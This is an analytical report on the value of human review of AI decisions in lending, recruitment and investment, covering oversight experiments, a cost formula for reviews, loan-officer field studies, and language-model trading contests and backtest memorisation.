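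The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet the discriminatory AI still shifted choices against women and Italians, while the fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Human oversight therefore failed to remove the discrimination, and it also wasted useful predictions, since most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

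This result is better evidence of the participants' motives than of people's ability to detect a biased system, since the participants already knew which system they had. Following the discriminatory AI paid, and in later interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

Participants in a University of Washington experiment relied on AI much more heavily. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they picked three of five candidates to interview and tended to reproduce a simulated AI's racial bias. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, which may have given participants little reason to disagree with the AI. How much people rely on advice seems to depend heavily on the task, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. Field studies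 of loan officers are a better guide to real credit decisions.

### What one review is worth

These experiments show two ways for a reviewer to do badly: by letting errors through, and by overturning decisions that were right. Both belong in an estimate of what review is worth. The value of reviewing one decision is

*V* = *p*·*d*·*L* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*G* − *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *L* the loss avoided by catching it. The chance that the reviewer overturns a correct decision is *f*, and *G* is the loss from doing so. The cost of the review, *c*, includes the reviewer's time and any delay.

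Take some illustrative numbers for a loan, which do not come from any lender's data. Let *p* = 2%, *d* = 40%, *L* = $5,000, *f* = 3%, *G* = $800 and *c* = $10. The errors caught are worth 0.02 × 0.40 × $5,000 = $40 per review. The mistaken overrides cost 0.98 × 0.03 × $800 = $23.52. So

*V* = $40 − $23.52 − $10 = +$6.48.

Suppose the model improves, so that *p* falls to 1%. The first term halves to $20, the second rises slightly to $23.76, and *V* becomes −$13.76. The reviewer is as skilled as before but has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct decisions to spoil. With the other numbers unchanged, review stops paying for itself when *p* drops below about 1.7%. If the reviewer also becomes less attentive as errors become rare, *d* falls along with *p*, and the true threshold is higher.

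Mistaken overrides cost more than twice as much as the reviewer's time in this example. A lender could therefore gain a lot by teaching its reviewers when not to override a decision. At *p* = 1%, cutting *f* from 3% to 1% would bring *V* back to +$2.08.

The reviewer's skill also matters. At *p* = 2%, a reviewer has to catch about 34% of errors to break even. If the catch rates that Dissanayake and colleagues found in programming applied to these loans, which is far from certain, the bank would lose about $17 on each review by a beginner and gain about $24 on each review by an advanced reviewer.

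### What the average hides

The formula uses a single figure for *L*, but some errors cost far more than others. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 decisions at *p* = 1%, so that 100 are wrong. Ninety-nine of the errors cost $5,000 each and one costs $1 million. The one large error raises the average *L* to $14,950 and *V* from −$13.76 to +$26.04, which reverses the formula's answer.

This assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch the million-dollar error as any other. If she were certain to miss it, *V* would be −$13.96, and review would again be a waste of money. So the firm needs to know how often its reviewers catch the largest errors, and their average catch rate may be a poor guide. Reviewers can easily spot an order with three extra zeros, but they may miss a position that looks sensible until the market crashes.

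The firm's own records may not settle the question either. If such an error happens on average once in 10,000 decisions, a run of 10,000 decisions has about a 37% chance of containing none. A manager looking at such a run would conclude that the firm should remove the reviewers.

How much this matters depends on the business. In trading, a single order can cause a very large loss. A lender cannot lose much more than $10,000 on a $10,000 loan, so a very large loss in consumer lending usually means that one flaw has affected many loans, as when a model accepts the same forged pay slip from hundreds of applicants. Catching one case could expose the rest, and the *L* for that first catch should include all the loans the lender would otherwise have made.

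### Redesigning the review

Supporters of human oversight can reply that most of these failures come from badly designed review. Mitchell and colleagues propose many changes, including limits on what needs approval, planted errors, breaks, and regular practice without the AI. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends maximum workloads, the power to halt a system without fear of reprisal, and regular tests of how people decide unaided. Neither document includes a test of whether the changes work, but the formula gives some idea of what each change might achieve.

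Sending reviewers fewer and harder cases raises *p* among the cases they see. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time overall, and the lender refers the most doubtful 10% of applications, which contain half of the errors. Then *p* is 5% in the referred group, and with the earlier numbers each review is worth $67.20. The lender could spend three times as much on each review and still gain $47.20. This is probably the most promising redesign, but half of the errors would still go unreviewed. Hard cases may also be harder for the reviewer, which would lower *d*.

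Some evidence supports sharing work in this way. Sterz and colleagues describe research on conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of including the right one. If the set has one answer, the system decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people decided more accurately when they had to choose from such a set. A loan decision often has only two possible answers, though, so the method could select which cases the underwriter decides but could not narrow her options.

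Planted errors let a firm measure *d* directly. Staff insert some applications with known faults, make sure that none can lead to a real loan, and count how many the reviewers catch. The test covers only mistakes that somebody has already thought of. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 40% confidently from the break-even rate of 34%. With 400 planted errors it falls to about 2.5 points, and at $10 per review the test costs $4,000 in reviewers' time. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, but if alertness fades as fast as it seemed to in the programming experiment, a firm would have to plant them often.

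A firm can also require the reviewer to record a decision and the reasons before seeing the AI's answer. This should reduce automation bias, because the reviewer can't start from the AI's answer, and it also identifies cases that deserve a second look because the reviewer and the AI disagree. It makes each review slower and more expensive, so it suits large loans better than small ones. It might also make reviewers less willing to change their minds. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment already favoured applicants who matched their own preferences, and writing down a choice first could have made them stick to it even when the AI was right.

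## What loan officers add to automated lending decisions

Lending offers some of the best evidence on whether human review is worthwhile, because lenders record whether borrowers repay or default. Researchers have studied real lenders and run experiments with loan specialists, but their results disagree, partly because they do not all measure the same thing.

### What to compare

Let *Y*(AI) be a lender's average profit per application when the AI decides alone, *Y*(human) the profit when a loan officer decides alone, and *Y*(AI + human) the profit when the AI proposes and the officer can override it. The officer's contribution is then

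*Y*(AI + human) − *Y*(AI).

Some well-known studies instead measure *Y*(human) − *Y*(AI), which compares the officer working alone with the AI working alone. An officer who does worse than the AI on this measure can still be worth keeping. Suppose the AI decides 82 of 100 applications correctly and the officer, working alone, decides 70 correctly. When she reviews the AI's decisions, she corrects five of its 18 errors and changes two correct decisions to wrong ones. Together they get 85 right, three more than the AI alone, because she was usually right when she disagreed with it.

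The same comparison may give different results for repayment or fairness. An officer who refuses every doubtful applicant will lower the default rate but may also lower profit. A useful measure of fairness is the difference between groups in the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender refuses.

Researchers can also ask whether AI helps the officer, which they would measure as *Y*(AI + human) − *Y*(human). *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a registered trial that gives randomly chosen loan officers an AI assistant, is well suited to answering this question. But even if a bank finds that the assistant helps its officers a great deal, it may still not know whether it needs the officers.

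The largest comparison of loan officers with automated underwriting took place at one of the ten biggest US auto lenders. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports that the lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the machine or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 car dealerships led to 140,000 loans. The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, and its loans were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default.

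These results are strong evidence that the machine made better loans than the underwriters, but weaker evidence for removing underwriters who can override the machine, because nobody tested that arrangement. The figures are also averages per loan, so they don't reflect any extra business that underwriters may have won by offering lower rates. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, adds that data on refused applicants would help confirm that the machine and the underwriters received similar applications.

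### Overrides in trade credit and small-business lending

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) came closer to measuring the officer's contribution. It studied 428 suppliers that give trade credit, letting business customers pay for goods later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit line. At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended line.

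Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. Fewer of their debts went to collection agencies, and their customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate company, rose by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale. The suppliers with the slider moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and a few large increases, without lending more in total. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from finding good customers whom the model had underrated.

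The suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendation as far as their employers allowed. The experiment therefore measures the value of more discretion. The value of having a human involved at all could be larger or smaller. Costello and colleagues also count a slightly late payment as a default, which is much milder than a loss. Two months is a short time in lending, even for trade credit.

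*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender in China's Zhejiang province where loan officers made small-business loans until 2020 and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their risk. It refused so many applicants that the business stopped growing as planned. The company then hired new loan officers and gave them the final decision.

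The AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. In a sample of 18,490 loans from 2024, the officers approved an average credit line of 161,846 yuan, compared with the AI's recommended 126,947. They charged 14.5% interest instead of the recommended 18.2%, and gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay than the AI recommended.

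For each loan, Chen and colleagues calculate

*D* = 100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount lent.

The average *D* was −0.5, so the officers appear to have reduced profit by half a percent of the money lent. *D* was positive for 52% of the loans, but a small number of very bad decisions pulled the average down. After the researchers limited the extreme values, the worst *D* was still −27, while the best was +11.

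The average deserves little weight, because much of the AI's profit is hypothetical. In one example, the AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan, but an officer approved 200,000. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan and the lender made 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that on the AI's terms the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid in the same pattern, which gives a profit of 3,491 yuan and a *D* of 2.44. But a borrower who gets less money at a higher rate may repay differently or go to another lender.

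A more serious problem is that the AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, but the calculation treats them as if the lender had made them on the AI's terms. If the AI had refused the borrower in the example and the lender had left the money idle, the officer would deserve credit for the whole 5,933 yuan, and *D* would be 5.93. Likewise, the officer would deserve all the blame if a borrower the AI had refused went on to default. The sample also leaves out everyone the officers turned down, including applicants the AI would have accepted.

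### Soft information

The differences between loans are more informative than the average. Chen and colleagues argue that errors in the hypothetical profit are unlikely to be related to the officer's working conditions, which is plausible though not certain. They compared loans made under particular conditions with the rest:

| Condition | Difference in the officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent |
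|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.86 |
| Notes explain a past or current lawsuit | +0.60 |
| Notes are unusually long | +0.52 |
| Notes discuss suppliers and customers | +0.51 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.05 |
| Interest rate is no higher than the sales staff suggested | −0.93 |
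| Officer is behind the usual pace of approvals that day | −0.70 |
| Officer decides in the last working hour on Friday | −0.63 |
| Borrower already has loans elsewhere | −1.39 |
| Officer has little recent experience of the borrower's industry | −0.68 |
| Officer decides in the half hour before dinner | −0.37 |

The top five rows concern soft information, knowledge about a borrower that does not come as standard data. For example, a credit file may record that a business owner is involved in a lawsuit, and an officer who asks may learn that the owner is the one suing. One officer noted that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest. Loans with notes about family support had a contribution 858 yuan higher per 100,000 yuan lent than other loans.

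These are correlations, and an officer may write more about borrowers who were better risks to begin with. Models that include any one of the conditions, along with the month, industry and officer, explain only about 1% to 2% of the total variation, so a lender could not use the table to predict which individual overrides will pay.

The trade-credit experiment, which used random assignment, supports the same mechanism. The suppliers' improvement came from private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no clear difference to repayment for listed companies or for private companies on social media. Suppliers deal with their customers regularly and may hear about a delayed project or a new contract long before it reaches a credit bureau. However, the researchers did not register these subgroups in advance, so the exact dividing line between them may be partly due to chance.

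Soft information can be turned into data for an AI system to use. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, point out that even when a lender holds interviews, an AI system can analyse the video. An officer could also enter the son's promise in a form and leave the AI to weigh it. Someone would still have to ask the question, but might not need the power to override the AI. None of these experiments tests an arrangement in which officers only gather information and the AI decides.

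### Pay and personal ties

An officer who knows more than the AI may still use that knowledge badly if rewarded for something other than making good loans. The US auto lender placed restrictions on loans of more than 125% of the car's value to high-risk borrowers, and charged more for them. Its underwriters competed with other lenders for each loan. According to Indarte, they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed.

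The underwriters had a reason to place risky borrowers just below the 125% line, where they could offer a better rate, and the loans they made there did go to riskier borrowers. After three years, the default rate in that range was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'. The machine's profit advantage there was 7.5 points, nearly three times the overall gap. Some of its overall advantage therefore came from the underwriters' pay scheme.

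In Zhejiang, officers could earn a larger bonus by approving more loans, and the company displayed their progress on a large screen. In July 2024, it began giving equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's loans over the previous 12 months. After the change, the penalty associated with a shared home province shrank from 1.58 points to 0.40, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The benefit associated with family support rose from 0.41 to 1.34.

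However, the penalty for being behind on approvals grew from 0.55 to 1.01, perhaps because the number of loans still counted for half the evaluation. The penalty for handling borrowers with other loans doubled. Chen and colleagues suggest that focusing on quality made the work more demanding. They had no comparison group on the old scheme, so other changes in 2024 could explain part of these shifts. Still, a lender whose officers seem to reduce value should probably review their bonuses before removing the officers.

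A lender also needs to decide what it wants from its loan officers. When several suppliers were competing for the same customer, those with the slider for adjusting the model's output accepted worse credit risks than those without it. Their total orders also grew by 68% more. Costello and colleagues could not tell whether the extra orders came from the riskier customers, but a supplier may sensibly accept some late payments in return for sales. That choice will look like a mistake if the Credit2B model is built only to predict late payment.

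### Attention and difficult loans

These studies only partly support lenders' frequent practice of keeping people for difficult cases. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk auto loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got worse while the machine's stayed fairly steady. In Zhejiang, the largest penalty in the table was for borrowers who already owed money elsewhere, whose cases require the officer to combine many figures.

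People are not very good at weighing standard data. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Liu (2022) of another small-business lender, in which loan officers used fewer pieces of standard data than a model did and gave too much weight to the most noticeable ones. Tiredness probably makes this worse, though the effects of peak hours and the half hour before dinner were small.

Another explanation for the auto loans, from Indarte, is that complex loans may be easier to manipulate. If so, incentives would again partly explain the underwriters' poor results on them. One could test this by checking whether underwriters exploited the 125% line more often on complex loans.

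A case can also be difficult because the file contains too little information. A loan officer can then ask the applicant for more, which the model cannot do. Lenders that refer cases to officers based on the model's uncertainty will mix these cases with ones that are difficult only because they require so much calculation.

### When officers should disagree

Even an officer with good incentives has to decide how much weight to give the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong asked 149 US loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to judge real past applications with known outcomes. Each specialist made 50 decisions, ten under each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for each correct one. Each application showed the loan amount, income, age, time in the current job and three credit scores.

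Without AI, the specialists were right 68% of the time, barely better than the 66% they would have achieved by approving everyone. When they also saw the AI's estimated probability of repayment, they were right 70% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement. When they saw only whether the probability was above or below 50%, they were right 74% of the time and decided about 7% faster than when they saw the exact probability. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time.

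It may seem strange that people did better with less information. The reason is that they gave the AI too little weight. Suppose a specialist's own reading of the file suggests a 40% chance of repayment and the AI's score is 60%. If she gives the AI a weight of 0.3, her estimate is

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46%,

and she refuses the loan. Now suppose she sees only that the score is above 50%, and knows that such scores average 80%. Her estimate becomes 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52%, and she approves, as the AI would have done. The cut-off has to be in the right place: when Dreyfuss and Hoong used 30% or 70% instead, accuracy was about the same as with no AI.

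On this measure, the specialists' contribution was negative in every condition, and at best it was −8 percentage points. But the AI had already used everything in the file, and the specialists could not telephone the applicant to learn more. The result therefore shows the harm overrides do when the officer has no additional information. The payment scheme also weighted both kinds of error equally, whereas a real lender usually loses far more on a default than by turning down a borrower who would have repaid.

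A field experiment on loan evaluation produced a more favourable result. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University discusses his paper *The Power of Disagreement*, which varied whether evaluators could see the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators who saw the reasons did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their overrides were better chosen. Lu says that human and algorithm together outperformed either alone.

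The improvement came from a few cases in which the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. For example, a model might rate an applicant as risky while listing a long record of repaying on time among its main factors. An evaluator who noticed this had a specific reason to look again. Excessive disagreement, however, made decisions worse. Lu's account gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a lender cannot tell from it whether the improvement would cover the cost of the evaluators.

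The result also seems to conflict with the experiment on clinicians, who did worse when a readable explanation came with a wrong recommendation. Both can be true, because an explanation may expose a bad recommendation or make it more persuasive, depending on whether the reader checks it against the case. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants acting as lending officers reviewed real requests for $10,000 and often chose not to learn why the AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another. A lender that relies on explanations may therefore have to show them by default.

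### Fairness to applicants

According to Lu, the evaluators' overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. This is the most encouraging result on fairness in these studies. Refusing creditworthy people harms them, and the lender may never discover the mistake because they have no chance to repay.

Loan officers can reduce wrongful refusals overall while widening the gap between groups. Suppose an AI refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants from a lender's home region and 14% of those from elsewhere. Loan officers who more readily trust people from their own region then reduce these rates to 5% and 12%. Both groups are better off than under the AI alone, but the gap grows from 4 to 7 percentage points. A lender that looked only at total refusals would see the improvement but miss the wider gap.

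The figures from Zhejiang suggest that such favouritism can occur. Officers contributed less on loans to borrowers from their own province, as would be expected if they had been too generous to them. The study measures the cost to the lender, but not whether anyone else went without a loan. Where there are few lenders, a biased officer may be able to shut a business out of credit.

A lender also can't count on loan officers to correct a biased model, as the European Commission's experiment with banking and recruitment professionals showed. People may add their own preferences to the model's bias without removing either. A model's bias is at least easier to measure than a person's, because the lender can run the same application through the model twice, changing only the applicant's nationality.

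### Why the results differ

These studies probably disagree mostly because the humans in them had different information. The suppliers knew their customers, and the Zhejiang officers could question applicants for half an hour. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists had only a short file that the AI had already used. Indarte asked whether algorithms would do worse where there is more soft information, such as in small-business lending. The Zhejiang data suggest that officers there contribute more when they use soft information, but they don't show that the officers' average contribution is positive.

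It also matters whether people can choose which cases to decide. A typical supplier on Credit2B had over 7,000 customers and could leave the slider alone unless it knew something about a customer. The Zhejiang officers had to set the terms of every loan, even when they had no special insight, and the specialists in the experiment also had to decide every case. Lu's finding that a few well-chosen overrides produced the gains also suggests that this choice matters. Optional overrides may well be worth more than compulsory decisions, though no one has tested this by randomly assigning officers to one or the other.

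An officer can improve on an AI's decision only when it is wrong, so the more accurate the AI is, the less an officer can add. The auto lender's system dates from 2013 and the trade-credit experiment from 2018. Newer systems can read documents and images as well as tables of numbers, so the benefit that Costello and colleagues found may be smaller today.

A good model can also have a badly set approval threshold. The officers in Zhejiang approved so many applicants whom the AI would have refused that they were in effect running a different credit policy, not just correcting occasional errors. The company might have achieved part of the same growth by lowering the AI's threshold, a strategic decision that doesn't require an officer to meet each applicant. A fair test would compare the officers with an AI that used the lower threshold.

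Finally, the size of the loan determines whether an officer's improvement to the decision is worth paying for. An improvement of half a percentage point is worth 800 yuan on a loan of 160,000 yuan but only 50 yuan on a loan of 10,000, while the half-hour interview costs the same for both. This is one reason to expect lenders to automate small consumer loans first, even if officers would judge some of them better.

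### An applicant with a thin file

Small loans can matter a great deal to the people who want them. Suppose a woman who has recently moved to the country needs $2,000 to repair the car she drives to work. Her credit file covers only a few months. The lender will make $150 if she repays and lose $1,200 if she defaults, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is about 89%. The AI estimates 85%, mostly from the record of other people with short files. The expected profit is

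0.85 × $150 − 0.15 × $1,200 = −$52.50,

and the AI recommends refusal.

An officer could call the applicant's employer and look at her bank statements. Suppose that half of such applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half 75%, and make the generous assumption that the officer can always tell them apart. A loan to someone in the better half has an expected profit of $82.50, so each enquiry is worth $41.25 to the lender on average. If an enquiry takes $45 of the officer's time, the lender loses $3.75 on each one and does better to refuse all these applicants.

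If losing the car would cost the applicant $5,000 in wages, and the same is true of others like her, each enquiry is worth about $2,500 to applicants on average, minus the harm that debt does to the few who default. The officer slightly reduces the lender's profit but is very valuable when the interests of both sides are counted.

A loan officer might still misjudge an applicant with a thin file. Suppliers improved on the model for companies with little public information, but they had dealt with those companies themselves. The auto underwriters did worst on the loans whose outcomes were hardest to predict. An officer who only rereads the file will probably do no better than the AI, even if the applicant has a legal right to human review.

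The lender would do better to make the enquiry cheaper than to start with a $500 loan, which would let the applicant build a record but would not pay for her car repair. Software could request the bank statements and the employer's confirmation, leaving the officer to have a short conversation and make the decision. If that cut the cost of an enquiry from $45 to $20, the lender would gain $21.25 each time and would have its own financial reason to make the call.

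## What human managers and advisers add to automated investment decisions

A loan officer who phones an employer learns something that wasn't in the credit model's data, but a fund manager who buys shares in large companies rarely has that advantage, because thousands of other investors read the same filings and news. In an automated investment business, people can still choose the strategy, override individual trades, or persuade clients to follow the advice.

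Someone has to choose the strategy even under AI-only execution, since the strategy is part of the mandate. A firm that removes human approval gives up human overrides of the AI's decisions. It may also find it harder to persuade clients to follow advice that no person has checked.

### A banker with the final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that measured overrides and persuasion separately. It was run with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from a lending platform to estimate the risk of default from seven facts about each loan, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income. It was right about 73% of the time on loans not used in training. The AI-only advice was to invest whenever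 the expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money.

Researchers had 27 experienced bankers each judge ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating, to produce advice with a human in the loop. The bankers had the final say, and the researchers paid them for correct recommendations. The bankers moved towards the AI's view but still disagreed with its recommendation 30% of the time.

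These disagreements did not clearly change the quality of the advice. The bankers' final recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). Those two figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −8 to +2 points, so the bankers may have done some harm but are unlikely to have helped much. Like Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists, they had no information beyond what the AI had already used, which in this case was seven facts.

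The researchers then offered advice on ten of the loans to customers visiting two branches. Each customer had €100 to invest in each loan and decided both before and after seeing the advice. A lottery determined whose choices would pay out. Some customers received the AI's advice, and others received the bankers' most common final recommendation, which the researchers described as coming from a banker who had worked with AI. Both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten loans.

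Among the 130 customers in the analysis, those told that a banker was involved followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often than those given pure AI advice, after adjustment for differences in the advice and the customers. On the four loans where the two sets of advice were identical, the rates were 79% and 68%. The difference was mostly in the riskier loans. A third group received the bankers' advice without being told about the AI, and followed it about as often as the group told that a banker was involved. A later online experiment suggested that a banker's involvement made people feel more comfortable but did not make them think the advice was more accurate.

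What this persuasion is worth depends on the advice. Suppose the advice is right with probability *q*, and a customer who rejects it does the opposite. If customers follow it in an extra 15.5% of decisions, the share of correct decisions changes by

0.155 × (2*q* − 1).

At *q* = 0.7, the share of decisions that customers get right rises by 6.2 percentage points. At *q* = 0.4, it falls by 3.1 points, because the banker also makes bad advice more persuasive. Yang and colleagues give a similar warning. They also estimate that customers' payoffs were 45% higher with the banker. The estimate uses logarithms, which give very heavy weight to a loan that loses nearly everything, so it doesn't mean that customers earned 45% more money on average.

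A bank that wanted its bankers only to persuade customers to follow the AI's advice could have them explain the advice without changing it. The bank would have to tell customers this, because they may assume that the banker could have rejected the advice.

### Thirty years of simulated stock picks

The most impressive result for AI investing without human help comes from a simulation. In *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025), Ed deHaan and colleagues at Stanford and Boston College built an AI analyst that used public information to rework the portfolios of US mutual funds from 1990 to 2020. They estimate that it would have earned the average fund an extra $17.1 million per quarter, or $68.4 million a year. That is 3.4% of a $2 billion fund, and few managers beat their index by that much for long.

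A historical simulation can't show that a fund would have earned this money. It leaves out the price rise that a real fund often causes when it buys a small company's shares, and the withdrawals that clients make after a bad year. If many funds had used the same analyst, they would also have competed for the same bargains.

Even if a model learns only from data that existed at the time, its design also benefits from hindsight, because researchers in the 2020s know which kinds of data and which methods turned out to be useful. A manager in 1990 had neither that knowledge nor the computing power. The $17.1 million is therefore better read as an estimate of the value managers left unused in public information than as a forecast of what an AI fund would earn today.

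The simulation also compares the AI with what managers actually did. In the terms used for lending, this is closer to *Y*(AI) − *Y*(human), and it does not measure what a fund's managers could add by overriding the AI.

### What language models remember

Historical tests are much less reliable for language models, because a model may have been trained on text that reveals the outcome, such as later articles explaining why a share rose or fell on a certain date. As ThinkAdvisor (2026) points out, a current model tested on the markets of March 2020 has already learned how that month turned out. Even if the model looks nothing up, a company's name and an approximate date may be enough for it to favour shares it associates with success.

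Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this recall directly in *Profit Mirage*, using 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. One question was about Nvidia's closing price on March 15, 2022, and an answer within 1% of $229.73 earned full marks. Three leading models averaged about 85% on prices, about 90% on trends over several weeks or months, and 93% on how shares had reacted to particular events.

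The researchers then ran five published trading agents, all using the GPT-4o model, over two six-month periods. The first was in 2021, well before the model's training data ended in October 2023, and the second was in the second half of 2024. The agents picked shares from the Nasdaq-100, an index of large US companies, which rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second. Yet the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period.

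Li and colleagues describe this as profits evaporating, which is a little too strong, because an agent whose return fell from 60% to 30% would still have beaten the index comfortably. Two periods with the same index return can also differ in which shares rose, and the developers may have tuned their agents to older data. Still, all five agents' returns fell by at least half, and the models' strong recall is an obvious explanation.

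In another test, the researchers altered the agents' information, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing past prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. This is weaker evidence of memory, because an agent that always outputs "buy" would keep 100% of its predictions without using any memorized data.

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) discusses a MarketWatch article about an AI agent designed by JPMorgan strategists, which sorts economic conditions into four types and chooses a mix of assets for each. MarketWatch's reconstruction of the agent beat a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds in a historical test. But a language model can recognise the 2008 crisis or the Covid crash from the figures alone, so hiding the dates may not stop it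 from using what it learned about those periods in training. The safest test uses prices from after the model's training ended, preferably prices that nobody knows yet.

### Contests with real money

Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, is the best-known test of this kind. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six leading models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures with no human intervention. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that each model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its account every two to three minutes, but no news. Each model could buy, sell, hold or close a position, and chose the size of each trade and how much to borrow.

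According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished the contest with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four models ended with between $4,126 and $5,799. Together the six lost about 30% of their money in just over two weeks. Bitcoin ended close to where it had started, so holding it would have beaten four of the six.

One trade shows how the losses could become so large. On October 19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and used borrowed money to buy $67,000 worth of bitcoin. It set an order to sell if the price fell by about 1.5%, a drop that would have cost it a tenth of the account. The price rose instead, and by early the next day the account was up 23%. Claude finished the contest down 42%, so its results after three days were misleading.

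Nof1 itself says a single short season can't identify the best model. It also found that small changes to the instructions could noticeably change how a model traded. This sensitivity makes the results hard to generalise, but also shows that the people who write the instructions are making part of the investment decision.

The next season used US technology shares, and only 6 of its 32 results were profitable, according to Bloomberg's figures. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes Nof1's founder as saying that one model, Grok 4.20, made money in all four contests and gained 12% on average. The other seven models therefore had two profitable results out of 28. Grok's record could still be luck, because the four contests appear to have covered the same two weeks and one good bet on technology shares could have helped it in all of them.

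A contest with many models will usually produce at least one that makes a profit, even if each is more likely to lose money. If eight models each have an independent 30% chance of making a profit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. The median model's result is more informative than the best model's. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests and found a profitable model in every one, but the median model was profitable in only two.

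A professional firm might do better with the same models than these contests suggest, because the contestants lacked the private research and efficient trading systems of a large hedge fund. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting advantage. He added that when such strategies start working, outsiders won't hear about it for a while, since publicity would attract competitors. So public results probably leave out the best systems, though that doesn't mean those systems are good.

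Models do better on narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha, a firm that runs a fund using language models, tests whether models can predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates. ChatGPT had the best result, with 68% accuracy in the fourth quarter of 2025. This accuracy could be useful to a fund, but a correct earnings forecast makes money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it.

### What the rules around the model contribute

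Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says that language models need sophisticated software around them to have any chance of making money. The paper by Naja and colleagues gives the most detailed public record of such a system. All four researchers work for Hygentra, which sells the agents, so their findings call for caution, but they published the trades for others to check.

Four agents made 2,627 trades between February and August 2026, mostly in cryptocurrencies. About 82% of the trades were simulated at live market prices, and the rest were real orders. People gave each agent a strategy, such as following trends or betting on reversals. The model then chose what to trade, in which direction, and two exit prices. The software would close the trade at one price (the stop) to limit the loss, or at the other (the target) to take the profit. No agent was supposed to hold more than five positions at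 once.

The rules mostly worked as limits on losses. Measured by size, 97.5% of all losses fell within the stops, and the agents did not take bigger risks after losing. But the agent that lost money on average also kept 95.7% of its losses within its stops, and it still lost money when the researchers recalculated its results as if every stop had worked perfectly.

Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose a price moves randomly, and an agent sets its stop 0.8% below the purchase price and its target 2% above it. The price will reach the target first with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 2), or about 28.6%. The average profit is then

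0.286 × 2% − 0.714 × 0.8% = 0.

Moving the stop-loss or the profit target changes how often the agent wins and how much it wins, but its average profit stays at zero before fees. Rules can keep a bad run from ruining an account. To make a profit, the agent needs some ability to predict prices, or a reward for taking a risk that others avoid.

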